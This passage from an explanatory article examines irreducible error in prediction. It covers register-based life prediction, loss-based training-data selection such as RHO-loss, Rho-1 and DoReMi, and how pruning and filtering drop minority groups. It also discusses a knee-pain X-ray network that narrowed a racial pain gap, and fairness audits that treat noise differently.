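Researchers can test the supposed limits by using different information. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 had written as children. From these essays, language models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The essays therefore contained information that multiple-choice answers could easily leave out. But the method may not work as well for today's pupils, whose education is different.

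Government registers cover far more people than any survey. The best-known model built on register data is life2vec, a transformer that Savcisens and colleagues trained on Danish labour and health records. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of tokens. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it predicted individual mortality with about 78% accuracy, better than simpler models.

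That accuracy figure can't be compared with an R² of 0.19 for school grades, and it means little unless we know how many people died. If only 3% had died, predicting that everyone would survive would be right 97% of the time. The result shows that registers contain useful information about mortality, but not that they would have predicted Bella's grades. Lundberg and colleagues caution that the facts in registers may be less useful than those in a survey designed for research, even if registers cover more people.

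A direct comparison of survey and register data would use both to predict the same outcome. Researchers in the Netherlands have designed a challenge in which teams predict who will have a child, using either survey answers or population registers. If the register models did better, the difference could come from the larger number of people or from the different variables. Training the register models on samples as small as the survey would help separate these two effects.

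Zheng and Cheng's result for wages suggests another reason why some outcomes are easier to predict. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the later one, or when the forecast covers a very short time. An adult's hourly wage often changes little from year to year, whereas forecasters in the Challenge had to predict a nine-year-old's grades six years later. Registers can also make shorter forecasts possible, because officials update them continuously. A forecaster who made a new prediction for Bella after her father's death would have known about the death, which happened after the survey at age nine, but would have had less time to help her.

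## Training methods that skip examples judged to be noise

Social scientists estimate irreducible error to find out what their data can predict. People who train neural networks estimate it to avoid wasting training time on examples that no model could predict.

One way to save time is to skip examples the model already predicts well and train on those with the highest loss, but mislabelled examples also have high losses. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, randomly switched the labels of about 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary training reached 85% accuracy, but training on the highest losses reached only 28% because it kept selecting mislabelled images.

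### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Their alternative, RHO-loss, uses a reference model trained on held-out data. At each step, it draws a random batch of candidates, gives each one the score

score = current model's loss − reference model's loss

and trains on the tenth of the batch with the highest scores. An example the model has already learned gets a low score because its current loss is low. A mislabelled one should also get a low score, because the reference model can't predict the wrong label either.

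The score estimates how much learning an example would improve the model's predictions of the held-out labels. By Bayes' rule, this improvement equals the amount the example's own loss would fall if the model also learned the held-out data, so one can measure it without training on the example. Computing it exactly would require constant retraining, so Mindermann and colleagues train a reference model, often a small one, once on the held-out data alone.

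"Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt" uses the term "irreducible holdout loss" for the loss of a reference model trained on a separate set of examples. This loss reflects only what that one model failed to predict after seeing those examples, so a different model may be able to reduce it. In the paper's largest experiment, the reference model's accuracy was 62%, and the main model reached 72%.

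That experiment used Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them wrongly labeled. With RHO-loss, one network reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, compared with 30 for ordinary training, and its final accuracy was 72% instead of 70%. Across several networks, RHO-loss took 18 times fewer training steps on average.

The saving in computation was much smaller, a factor of about 2.7. Scoring a candidate takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring ten to choose one takes over three times as much as training on the chosen one. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists two further uses of computation, training the reference model and running it over the whole training set, but developers can spread these over many training runs.

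### Selecting tokens and kinds of text

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied the same subtraction to single tokens. They first trained TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical web text, and tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of these, fell for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. Lin and colleagues think the tokens whose loss stayed high probably have high aleatoric uncertainty. That may be true of many of them, but the experiment shows only that one small model did not learn them in one training run.

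To select tokens, they trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, then trained TinyLlama only on the 60% of tokens where its loss most exceeded the reference model's. The other tokens stayed in the text as context. Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 66.2% instead of 55.8%. On two of the tests, the method reached the accuracy of ordinary training five to ten times faster.

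These gains come from selecting relevant text as well as from avoiding noise. The reference model was trained on worked mathematics similar to the tests, so a high score means a token is both learnable and relevant to mathematics. A sentence about a mathematician's childhood might be learnable and still get a low score.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) weights whole kinds of text, called domains. It trains a small reference model on the original mixture, then a second small model whose mixture changes as it trains. After each step, the method multiplies each domain's weight by e raised to that domain's excess loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one domain has an excess loss of 0.5 nats and another has 0.1, the ratio of the first weight to the second grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, in a single step. The weights averaged over the whole run set the mixture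 of training data for a much larger model.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of training data for a model with 8 billion. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched ordinary training in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its loss fell in all 22 domains, including those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and has little to learn from very unpredictable text.

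However, the weights depend on the small models as well as on the text. When Xie and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters, a different collection of web pages got the largest increase in weight.

### References that keep up with the model

A fixed reference model stops being useful once the main model predicts as well as it does. In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the Rho-1 experiment on a smaller scale and found that most scores had fallen towards zero or below within 3,000 steps. A negative score means the main model predicts the token better than the reference model, so the reference model's loss on that token was not irreducible.

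BLADE therefore replaces the reference model every 1,000 steps with a copy of the current main model, and briefly trains that copy on both trusted examples and the selected text. The table gives the results for TinyLlama with 5 billion candidate tokens.

| Training data | Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 16.7% | 315 |
| Random 60% | 14.7% | 189 |
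| Rho-1's 60% | 25.7% | 432 |
| BLADE's 60% | 29.7% | 494 |

Both selection methods took longer here than training on everything, but they gave higher accuracy. BLADE's lead over Rho-1 shrank to 1.9 points with a model of 13 billion parameters.

Another recent comparison, in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), is less favourable to selection. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.7% on a mathematics test after fine-tuning on all tokens, 14.7% with Rho-1 and 11.3% with randomly selected tokens. Fine-tuning on all tokens lowered its average on four general tests from 45.5% to 40.8%, but the average fell only to 44.9% with Rho-1 and 45.3% with random selection. Training on fewer tokens therefore seems to have preserved the model's general abilities, regardless of which tokens were selected.

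*Beyond Solvability* (2026) extends the idea from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning. It estimates how learnable each task is for a language model and uses the estimate to decide how often to train on that task.

### When the reference model has not learned a group

All these methods use the reference model's loss as an estimate of the irreducible loss. This estimate is too high for examples that the reference model could have learned but didn't. The losses in this table are made up.

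| Image | Current loss | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kind, not yet learned | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Common kind, already learned | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mislabelled | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Correctly labelled, from a rarely seen group | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

A loss of 3.0 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of 5%. That is reasonable for the mislabelled image, and no amount of training on other images should raise it much. The reference model gives the correct label for the rare-group image a probability of only 6%, because it has seen hardly any similar images. A model that had seen enough of them might have a loss of 0.1, which would make the true excess 2.9, the largest in the table. RHO-loss skips both images, although only the mislabelled one is noise.

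*Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) describes the same behaviour: noisy examples and outliers get low scores because both losses are high. Mindermann and colleagues intended this, since learning an unusual example helps little with the rest of the held-out data and so hardly lowers the average loss. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by keeping every image from 20 classes and only 6% of the images from the other 80. RHO-loss chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did, while selecting the images with the highest loss chose more.

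That is sensible for maximising average accuracy, but not if the model also has to work for people in small groups. Mindermann and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the method could help or harm minority groups, since a model learns common groups sooner and training may then prioritise rare ones. In the table, the image from the rare group would rank above the common kinds once the model had learned them. But it would score 0.2, against 0.1 for mislabelled images, and small errors in either model could reverse that order.

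Xie and colleagues argue that methods like DoReMi can help minority groups, because they focus on the domain with the largest excess loss instead of the average across domains. This works only if the group has its own domain and the reference model has learned it. DoReMi can't raise the weight of a dialect scattered across millions of web pages, because the dialect has no domain weight of its own.

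### Who gets dropped

RHO-loss can reconsider a skipped example later, but data pruning deletes examples before the final training starts. (Network pruning, which removes a model's weights, is a different technique. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) studies why it harms some groups more than others, but those groups' examples remain in the training data.)

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several data pruning methods by class. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images whose predicted probability of the correct label varies most during a first round of training. It had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 but very low accuracy on the worst class. With 10% of the images left, it had deleted some classes entirely, and it tended to cut most from the classes that a network trained on all the data found hardest. A likely reason is that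 the probability hardly varies for an image the network never starts to learn, so the method discards that image just as it discards one learned immediately.

Most of the other methods removed more from the easy classes, but even they rarely improved accuracy on the worst class. Light pruning does much less damage. *Beyond neural scaling laws*, a 2022 paper on data pruning, found that removing 20% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, barely changed accuracy in any of its 1,000 classes, though the hardest classes lost slightly more.

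Outlier filters can treat groups much more unevenly. In *Picket*, Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) corrupted 20% of the records in two datasets about people, then had four filters each remove 20% of the records. A perfect filter would have removed only the corrupted ones. For each filter, they calculated the share of clean records it kept from minority groups, minus the share it kept from the majority. These are the differences, in percentage points, when the corruption was random.

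| Filter | By race (Adult dataset) | By language (Marketing dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | −45 | −56 |
| One-class SVM | −3 | −47 |
| Robust variational autoencoder | −3 | −8 |
| Picket, their own method | −5 | −37 |

When isolation forest kept 90% of the majority's clean records, for example, it kept only 45% of those from racial minorities. *FairOD* (2020) explains that outlier detectors look for rare records, and that members of a small social group are rare by definition. But the size of the effect in the table depends heavily on the method.

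Filters for web text compare pages with a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, instead of estimating irreducible loss, but they can also discard useful text because it is unfamiliar. *AboutMe* (2024) found that such filters favour the writing of people in some social roles over others. It also cites a study in which GPT-3's quality filter favoured school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas. Filtering doesn't always remove more mentions of disadvantaged groups, however. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one quality filter removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of the mentions of women from postcolonial countries.

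Researchers also drop small groups by hand when preparing data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 experiments from 142 papers and found that excluding minorities at this stage was widespread, often just to reduce several groups to two.

### The case for removing examples

Keeping every example can also lower accuracy, possibly for rare groups. A common way to help a group with poor accuracy is to retrain with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong, but these include annotation errors. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) removed outliers from these examples before retraining. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this improved accuracy for the worst group and hardly changed it for the others. Some of the removed examples were annotation errors. Results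 on a fact-checking dataset were more mixed.

Developers can also choose which examples to remove to make a model fairer. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, started from a method that reduces gender bias by adding a copy of every text with the gendered words swapped. They kept only the copies for which the swap changed the model's prediction most, along with a random selection of the originals. On three datasets of sexist or toxic comments, models trained on this smaller set, at most half the size of the full one, were fairer than models trained on every text and copy.

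### Quotas for classes and groups

Vysogorets and colleagues propose deleting images at random within each class, but keeping more from classes with higher error rates. If two classes have 1,000 images each and error rates of 10% and 30%, a developer who wants to keep 1,000 images in total would keep 250 from the first class and 750 from the second. Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. Training on the full dataset with more weight on harder classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

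They explain the trade-off with two overlapping classes divided by a single cut-off on one measurement. With equal numbers of training examples, the best cut-off misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the more spread-out one. With twice as many examples from the spread-out class, the error is 9.1% for both, and the average rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%. No cut-off can remove the errors caused by the overlap, but the choice of training data affects how they are divided between the classes.

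If a class has a high error rate because its labels are bad, a quota based on error rates would keep more of those bad labels. The quota also requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

Ranking examples within each group avoids comparing a rare group with a common one. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) ranks examples by the reference model's loss separately for each source dataset, then keeps the middle of each ranking. If most correctly labelled images from the rare group have a loss near 2.8, an image with that loss would stay because it is typical of its group. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Trusting Fair Data*, likewise require every group to remain represented when developers delete data to make a training set fairer.

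### Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

Quotas protect a group as a whole, but they don't show which of its examples are mislabelled. A more direct test is to give the reference model more data. If the developer added a few hundred correctly labelled images from the rare group to the held-out set, the reference model's loss on the rare image might fall from 2.8 to 0.6, raising the image's score from 0.2 to 2.4. For a cat labelled "dog", adding correctly labelled pictures of cats would instead raise the loss, because the reference model would assign a lower probability to "dog". Mindermann and colleagues similarly propose training the reference model on an unbiased held-out set, to specify that all groups are equally important.

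If there are no more images to collect, the developer can add altered copies of the few available, such as cropped or mirrored versions. The developer must not copy the image being tested, because a network can memorise even a wrong label. A fall in the loss on that image is good evidence that it was learnable. If the loss stays high, the label may be wrong, but the new images may also have been too few or too unlike the real variety within the group.

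People can relabel the remaining doubtful examples before anyone deletes them. If several annotators agree on a different label, the developer can correct it and keep the image. If they confirm the original label, the image was merely hard for the model, and more images like it would be useful. If they disagree, a soft label can record the share who chose each label. Relabelling costs far more per example than computing a loss, so it makes sense mainly for examples on which both models have high losses. Annotators from outside a group may also agree on a label that its members would consider wrong, as Fleisig and colleagues' work on offensive language suggests.

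## Knee pain that X-ray grades did not explain

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis in the United States report more pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. Osteoarthritis breaks down the cartilage in the joint, sometimes until bone grinds against bone. Radiologists usually grade the damage on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from studies of white British people in the 1950s.

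The extra pain could come from damage that the grade doesn't capture, or from causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation. Earlier studies seemed to support causes outside the knee, because adjusting for the grade hardly reduced the racial gap in pain. The cause affects treatment, since surgery and physiotherapy can help with a damaged joint but not with stress.

But the grade predicts pain poorly in patients of any race. Some people with badly damaged joints feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays are in severe pain. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) suggested that the link between X-rays and pain may look weak because analyses have left out the X-ray features that best identify painful knees.

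### Predicting what patients report

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues published a test of the two explanations in *Nature Medicine*. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Their sample contained 4,172 patients from five sites, who each made up to five visits over four years. They counted each knee at each visit as one observation, for a total of 36,369.

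The patients answered a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the others, 97% of whom were white. That is a large gap, since the standard deviation of all the scores was 16.2 points.

Researchers had often trained neural networks to reproduce the radiologist's grade. Pierson and colleagues instead trained one to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray alone. They also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

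They trained and tuned the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295. They then used regression to estimate how much of each gap in pain remained among patients with the same X-ray grade, and among patients with the same network score.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
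| Annual income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| No college degree and others | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap, and the network's score accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval, 33% to 56%). For about a fifth of the observations, the researchers also had radiologists' scores of an MRI scan. On those observations, the MRI scores accounted for only 2% of the racial gap, while the network's score accounted for 52%.

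### Irreducible from the grade, reducible from the image

A radiologist who reduces an X-ray to a grade may discard useful information. With only five grades and thousands of patients, the average pain at each grade is close to the best possible prediction from the grade alone. This prediction explained 10% of the variance in pain. The network, which used the pixels, explained 16%, so the pixels made it possible to reduce some of the error that was irreducible from the grade alone. The irreducible error given the pixels may be lower than the network's error.

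The network reduced squared error for individual patients by only about 7%, and most of the variation in pain remained unexplained. The effect on the racial gap was much larger because the grade's errors differed by race. Among patients with the same grade, Black patients reported more pain on average, and the network tended to predict more pain for them.

When Pierson and colleagues divided the network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, the grouped scores still explained 15% of the variance in pain, so the network's advantage did not come simply from using a finer scale. The grouped scores matched the radiologist's grade only 49% of the time. The network's score also predicted pain equally well after the researchers adjusted for all the features that radiologists already record, so the network was not just combining those features.

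If a hospital had predicted pain from the grade alone, it would have underestimated Black patients' pain by about 8 points on average and overestimated everyone else's by about 1.6. No other formula based only on the grade could have removed this difference, so a hospital that excused irreducible errors would have concluded that its predictions were as fair as its information allowed. Adding race as an input would have corrected the averages, but it would not have shown whether Black patients' extra pain came from the knee.

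Pierson and colleagues also trained a network to predict the grade, and it explained 87% of the variance in radiologists' grades. A hospital that treated the grade as the truth would have considered this an excellent model and had even less reason to worry, although the grades accounted for hardly any of the racial gap in pain.

Low error is therefore a poor reason for choosing a prediction target. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that models predicted surgery better than worsening symptoms, with median AUCs of 0.87 and 0.79. But whether someone has surgery also depends on their access to care. If Black patients have fewer operations than other patients with equally painful knees, a network trained to predict surgery may learn to give them lower scores.

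### Training without Black patients

Pierson and colleagues suspected that the network's advantage came from its varied training data, in which 17% of patients were Black. They retrained it without any Black patients, then compared it with five networks trained on sets of the same size, made by removing other patients at random.

The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap by roughly 20%, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. The networks trained on diverse data reduced it by roughly 45% on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade did, and also predicted pain better overall. Removing all patients with low incomes, or all those without a college degree, from the training data had similar effects to removing Black patients.

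One explanation is that some painful kinds of damage are more common in Black patients, so a network must be trained on enough of their X-rays to learn to detect that damage. But a network trained on diverse data could also have learned to recognise race and to predict more pain for Black patients whatever the state of their knees.

### Whether the network was recognising race

This is a realistic concern. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) showed that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images, which human experts cannot do. The AUC for identifying Black patients was at least 0.95 on chest X-rays, 0.92 on neck X-rays and about 0.9 on hand X-rays. The AUC remained high when the researchers tested the chest networks on images from other hospitals, and when they removed the brightest parts of the image, which show dense bone. They did not test images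 of knees.

A made-up example shows how recognising race could mislead. Suppose Black and white patients had equally damaged knees on average, but Black patients had 10 points more pain for reasons outside the knee. A network that accurately measured the damage and also recognised race would add 10 points to its prediction for every Black patient. Black and white patients with the same prediction would report the same pain on average, so the network would appear to explain the whole gap, even though none of it came from the knee.

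Pierson and colleagues' score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. The predicted change in pain for each point of the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. The score also predicted pain better than the grade both among Black patients and among the other patients. These results rule out the possibility that the network recognises only race. So does the size of the gap, since race alone would explain only about 6% of the variance in pain.

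However, the network in the example would pass both tests, because it also measures damage. The tests show that the score contains information about pain other than race, but they don't show that this information reduced the racial gap.

The network trained without Black patients is better evidence because it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly 20% of the racial gap in pain, more than twice as much as the grade, which is hard to explain by recognition of race. The cause of the increase to 45% with diverse training data is less certain. It could be types of damage that are more common in Black patients, recognition of race, or both.

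A more direct test would be to train a probe, like those used on language models, to predict race from the network's activations. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, and identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. Banerjee and colleagues also write that the knee network could not identify race, but Pierson and colleagues describe only the indirect checks. Even if a probe could predict race from the knee network's activations, that would not prove that the network used race to predict pain.

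The network could also have learned to predict pain by recognising where a patient had been X-rayed, if patients at some sites reported more pain. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case of such a shortcut, in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. To check for this, Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 7% for the grade. Site-specific signals can't explain that result, but the network could still have achieved it by recognising patients' race, since that works across hospitals.

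They also covered small areas of an X-ray to see which ones changed the prediction. In the example they published, the most important areas were in and around the joint, where one would expect damage, so the prediction probably didn't depend on labels or other marks on the image. But *Mask of Truth*, a later study of medical images, found that a network may rely on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

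### What the score might measure

Pierson and colleagues could not say which features of the knee their network used. In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, Amanda Nelson, an arthritis researcher who was not involved in the study, suggests that the network may detect places where bone is starting to harden just below the cartilage, which radiologists can miss.

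Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the study attributes the extra pain to the knee without giving a causal explanation. The criticism is fair because a feature can predict pain without causing it. For instance, someone whose knee hurts might stand differently during the X-ray, and a network could learn to predict pain from the posture.

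The score did predict later changes. Among patients with the same pain at the first visit, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Their X-ray grades also worsened slightly more. These results suggest the score measures the disease to some extent, but they don't show how much of the racial gap the disease causes.

Even if the whole 43% comes from damage in the knee, a gap of 6.1 points remains. Some of it could come from stress or other causes outside the knee, and some could come from damage that the X-ray doesn't show or the network didn't learn to recognise. Researchers who attributed all of the remaining gap to causes outside the knee would repeat the mistake made earlier with X-ray grades.

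### Who would qualify for surgery

Formal guidelines for knee replacement require only that an X-ray shows some damage, but in practice patients with higher X-ray grades are more likely to have the operation. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids, compared with other patients.

Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for surgery if the patient reports severe pain and the X-ray grade is at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, setting the threshold so that the same number of knees counted as severely damaged. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, while the share that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

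They call this analysis speculative, since they had no data on how surgeons decide and could not test whether the additional patients would benefit. If the network partly recognises race, the new rule could send some people for major surgery when their pain doesn't come from the joint.

A better score would not remove the other obstacles to knee replacement. *Learning Unbiased Image Segmentation* (2023) lists several reasons for the racial difference in knee replacements, including that Black patients are less willing to have surgery, more often go to hospitals that do few of these operations, and have worse results. It adds that bias among surgeons probably plays a significant role.

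The network might also be more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. Grote and Keeling say this is speculative, but argue that doctors could still use such a network if their final decisions were fair to both groups. A doctor might, for example, correct for the network's weaknesses when treating white patients.

### Evidence from other patients

Pierson and colleagues wrote that their findings needed validation in independent populations, but many later studies of knee X-rays have used the same patients. Of the studies in the 2026 review, 97% trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only 27% tested them on outside data. Those studies predicted how the disease would progress, but Byrum (2023) also used more than 50,000 X-rays from this source to predict current pain.

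*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger and more diverse collection that is now available, with X-rays of 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, from four hospitals affiliated with Emory University. Black patients reported an average knee pain of 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and white patients 3.6. Chavoshi (2025), in *Leveraging Pre trained Medical Image*, used images of 17,157 of these patients to compare several kinds of network for predicting pain. A full test of Pierson and colleagues' explanation would also have to measure how much of the racial gap in pain the predictions account for, and whether they depend on recognising race.

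Other work on the Emory patients supports the claim that the grade influences who gets surgery. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 people with osteoarthritis into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, the damage was only moderate but pain averaged 8.1 out of 10, and 54% of the patients were Black. In another, the damage was more severe but pain averaged 4.0, and 29% were Black. Within three years, about 18% of the first group had a knee replacement, compared with 28% of the second.

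Each increase of one standard deviation in the grade doubled the rate of surgery, while the same increase in pain raised it by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The 5% is hard to interpret because the analysis also adjusted for the three groups, which were partly defined by pain. White patients had surgery at a 50% higher rate than Black patients with the same grade, pain, age, sex and group. The data did not include insurance, income or patients' preferences, any of which could explain part of this difference.

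Alkhatatbeh and colleagues suggest that doctors could offer people in the high-pain group early pain management and refer them for pain that arises in the nervous system, instead of repeatedly treating the joint. That may be right for many of them, but the researchers judged their pain disproportionate by comparing it with the X-ray grade, so they can't tell whether the X-rays contain damage that the grade missed. A network trained to predict pain, and tested for whether it recognizes race, could help identify the patients whose joints do need treatment.

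## Fairness audits that set aside irreducible error

A fairness audit of a prediction model usually compares its error rates for different groups of people, such as men and women. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available records, even the best possible model will make more errors for that group. Researchers disagree about whether an audit should count this part of the difference in error rates as unfair.

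### Equalising only the errors blamed on the model

*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) proposes that developers equalise only epistemic errors, which come from uncertainty about the model, and ignore aleatoric errors, which come from noise in the data.

To tell epistemic errors from aleatoric ones, they train many classifiers that are almost equally accurate. If any two disagree about a person, that person is in what they call the ambiguous region, where they expect to find all the epistemic errors. If all the classifiers agree about someone and are wrong, they count the error as aleatoric.

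They have two ways of finding such classifiers. The faster one trains models to be accurate while limiting how much they agree with the best model. The more thorough one trains, for each person in the training data, the most accurate classifier that reverses the best model's decision about that person. With both, they keep only classifiers whose accuracy is close to the best model's, within one percentage point in their tests on real data.

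The final system picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision, with probabilities that balance the groups' error rates in the ambiguous region. Suppose one classifier's false positive rate there, the share of people with a negative outcome for whom it predicts a positive one, is 30 percentage points higher for women, and another's is 10 points higher for men. Using the first classifier a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time makes the expected rates equal. Outside the ambiguous region, all the classifiers agree, so the random choice doesn't affect the decision.

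On artificial data, the method kept identifying the same sparse clusters as ambiguous even with up to 20% of the labels reversed at random. Its accuracy was 88% or 89%, about the same as the best classifier's. A conventional method that equalised false positive rates over everyone reached 77%.

They also tested it on the COMPAS data, records of US criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The more thorough search put half the defendants in the ambiguous region. The table shows how many percentage points higher the false positive rate was for Black defendants than for white ones.

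| Classifier | Gap among all defendants | Gap in the ambiguous region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 19 | 11 | 66% |
| Conventional method | −2 | −34 | 66% |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 14 | 1 | 66% |

Their method nearly removed the gap in the ambiguous region but left a 24-point gap among the other defendants. The conventional method almost removed the overall gap without visible loss of accuracy, but it did so by creating a large gap in the opposite direction in the ambiguous region. On a second dataset, about people stopped by the New York police, the conventional method lowered accuracy from 75% to 65%.

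### Why equal total error can make predictions worse

In a made-up example, half of the patients in each of two equally large groups have a disease. A test is right for 90% of patients in group A and 70% in group B, and nothing else in the records helps predict the disease. The Bayes error is therefore 10% for group A and 30% for group B.

Without new information, a hospital can equalise the error rates only by raising group A's error rate to 30%, for example by reversing a quarter of group A's test results at random (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%). Many patients in group A would be misdiagnosed, and nobody in group B would be better off. This is a good reason not to require equal total error when one group's outcomes are noisier.

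But it does not justify leaving the noise out of the audit. Suppose the hospital uses a model that contradicts the test for 2.5% of patients in each group, for no good reason. Its error rate is 12% in group A and 31% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error with the current tests | 10% | 30% |
| Model's error | 12% | 31% |
| Excess error | 2 points | 1 point |
| Excess error if group B's test were as accurate as group A's | 2 points | 21 points |

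The model has the same flaw in both groups, but the flaw adds less error in group B, only because contradicting a test is more often right by luck when the test is poor. An audit that counts only excess error would therefore make the model look better for group B, even though patients in that group are more than two and a half times as likely to get a wrong diagnosis.

With a test as accurate as group A's, group B's Bayes error would fall to 10%. The error rate of the same predictions would then be 21 points above it. This is a realistic concern, since the knee-pain study found useful information in X-rays that the standard grade left out.

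The hospital can refuse to make group A's diagnoses worse and still treat the 31% error rate as a problem. It could look for a better test for group B, or order a second test before acting on the first result.

### Noise as a reason to measure more

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, recommend looking for the cause of a gap before forcing a model to be fair. They split each group's expected error into three parts, each with its own remedy:

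- Bias is error from a model that can't represent the group's pattern, so the remedy is a different kind of model.
- Variance is error that depends on which training examples the model happened to see, so the remedy is more examples.
- Noise is irreducible error, so the remedy is to measure more variables.

The hospital's model contradicts the test for 2.5% of patients. If these are different patients with each training sample, the flaw is variance, and it contributes 2.5 points of error in each group. The noise terms are 9.5 and 28.5 points, slightly below the Bayes errors because the model is sometimes right when it contradicts the test. The whole 19-point gap between the groups therefore comes from noise, which is more useful for the hospital to know than that the excess error is one point in one group and two in the other.

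Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can have equal expected errors for both unless it uses additional information or makes worse predictions than the Bayes-optimal model. They conclude that someone should try to collect that information, which is the opposite of what Ali and colleagues conclude.

In their first example, a random forest predicts whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 39% of the men who did and 45% of the women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this kind of gap by 40%. The researchers extrapolated the curves and estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. That gap could include bias as well as noise, and its estimated size depends on the shape of the curve, as the estimated entropy of text does.

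Nearest-neighbour estimates put the Bayes error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Few women in the data had high incomes, so their lower Bayes error does not show that the model serves them better. Outside managerial jobs, only 9% of women had high incomes. A model that predicted a low income for all of these women would be wrong for only 9% of them, but it would miss every high earner.

The largest problem was among managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables may explain managers' salaries better for men, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

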